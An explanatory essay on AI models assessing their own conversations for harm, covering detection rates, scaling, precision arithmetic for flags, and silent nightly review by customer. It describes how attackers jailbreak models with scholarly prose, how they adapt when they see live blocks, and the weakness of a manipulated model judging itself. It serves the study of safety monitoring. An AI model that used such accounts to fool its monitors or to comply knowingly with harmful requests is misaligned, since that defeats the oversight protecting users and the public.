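Zhang and colleagues compared Fable 5's assessments with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones. The classifier is also a model, so these figures measure agreement between two models. If jargon fooled both, the conversation would count as harmless and the 78% wouldn't change. Fable 5 also learned to make these assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have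 inherited its blind spots.

More capable models do much better. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the share caught at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic left all examples of fraud out of the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of it. This suggests that the model had learned a general concept of harm, which a defence against unfamiliar styles needs.

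O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker has just manipulated. A small separate classifier may interpret the conversation less well, but the attacker has not already manipulated it.

Whether a model can catch its own jailbroken answer depends on why the jailbreak worked. If the model recognised the harm and complied anyway, as competing objectives would suggest, then asking it afterwards whether the answer is harmful should often reveal the problem. If scholarly prose kept it from recognising the harm, it could easily make the same mistake again. But on the second pass it can also read its own answer, and backtranslation got good results by working from the answer alone.

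Self-assessment does poorly as a live filter. In Anthropic's tests, using it to block answers lowered attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts it had blocked and try something else. Anthropic instead runs it silently and groups the flags by customer each night for its safety team. Graham-Cumming recommended giving spammers no feedback for the same reason. Silent review can end a long-running operation, and it has exposed a romance-and-investment scam and a customer responsible for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, but it can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user.

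### How many flags are right

Harmful conversations are rare, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 1,000 of every million conversations are harmful, a system that catches 78% of them finds 780. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990. Only 780 of the 10,770 flags, or about 7%, are correct.

In general, if a share $h$ of conversations is harmful, the system catches a share $r$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

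$$\frac{rh}{rh+f(1-h)}.$$

The table repeats the calculation with other invented numbers. It assumes that the system still catches 78% at lower false-positive rates, which is generous because a stricter threshold normally makes the system miss more.

| Harmful per million | False-positive rate | Harmful caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
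| 1,000 | 0.05% | 780 | 500 | 61% |
| 100 | 1% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 78 | 500 | 13% |

At the rates in the first row, a system that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt nearly 13 harmless users for each harmful one. For silent review, 7% precision may be acceptable, because reviewers would have fewer than 11,000 conversations to check out of a million and could use the priority scores to decide where to start.

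Grouping flags by customer helps much more. If a harmless customer has 50 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more false alarms is about 1 in 7,000. A customer with ten harmful conversations that day would trigger about eight flags on average and stand out.

But false alarms aren't independent. Someone who studies toxins asks about them every day in the same technical language, and will keep setting off a classifier that often mistakes that language for harmful content. If each of a toxicologist's 50 harmless conversations has a 20% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least five flags is about 98%. The toxicologist's flag count will probably be similar to that of the customer with ten harmful conversations, so a reviewer has to read what they wrote to tell them apart.
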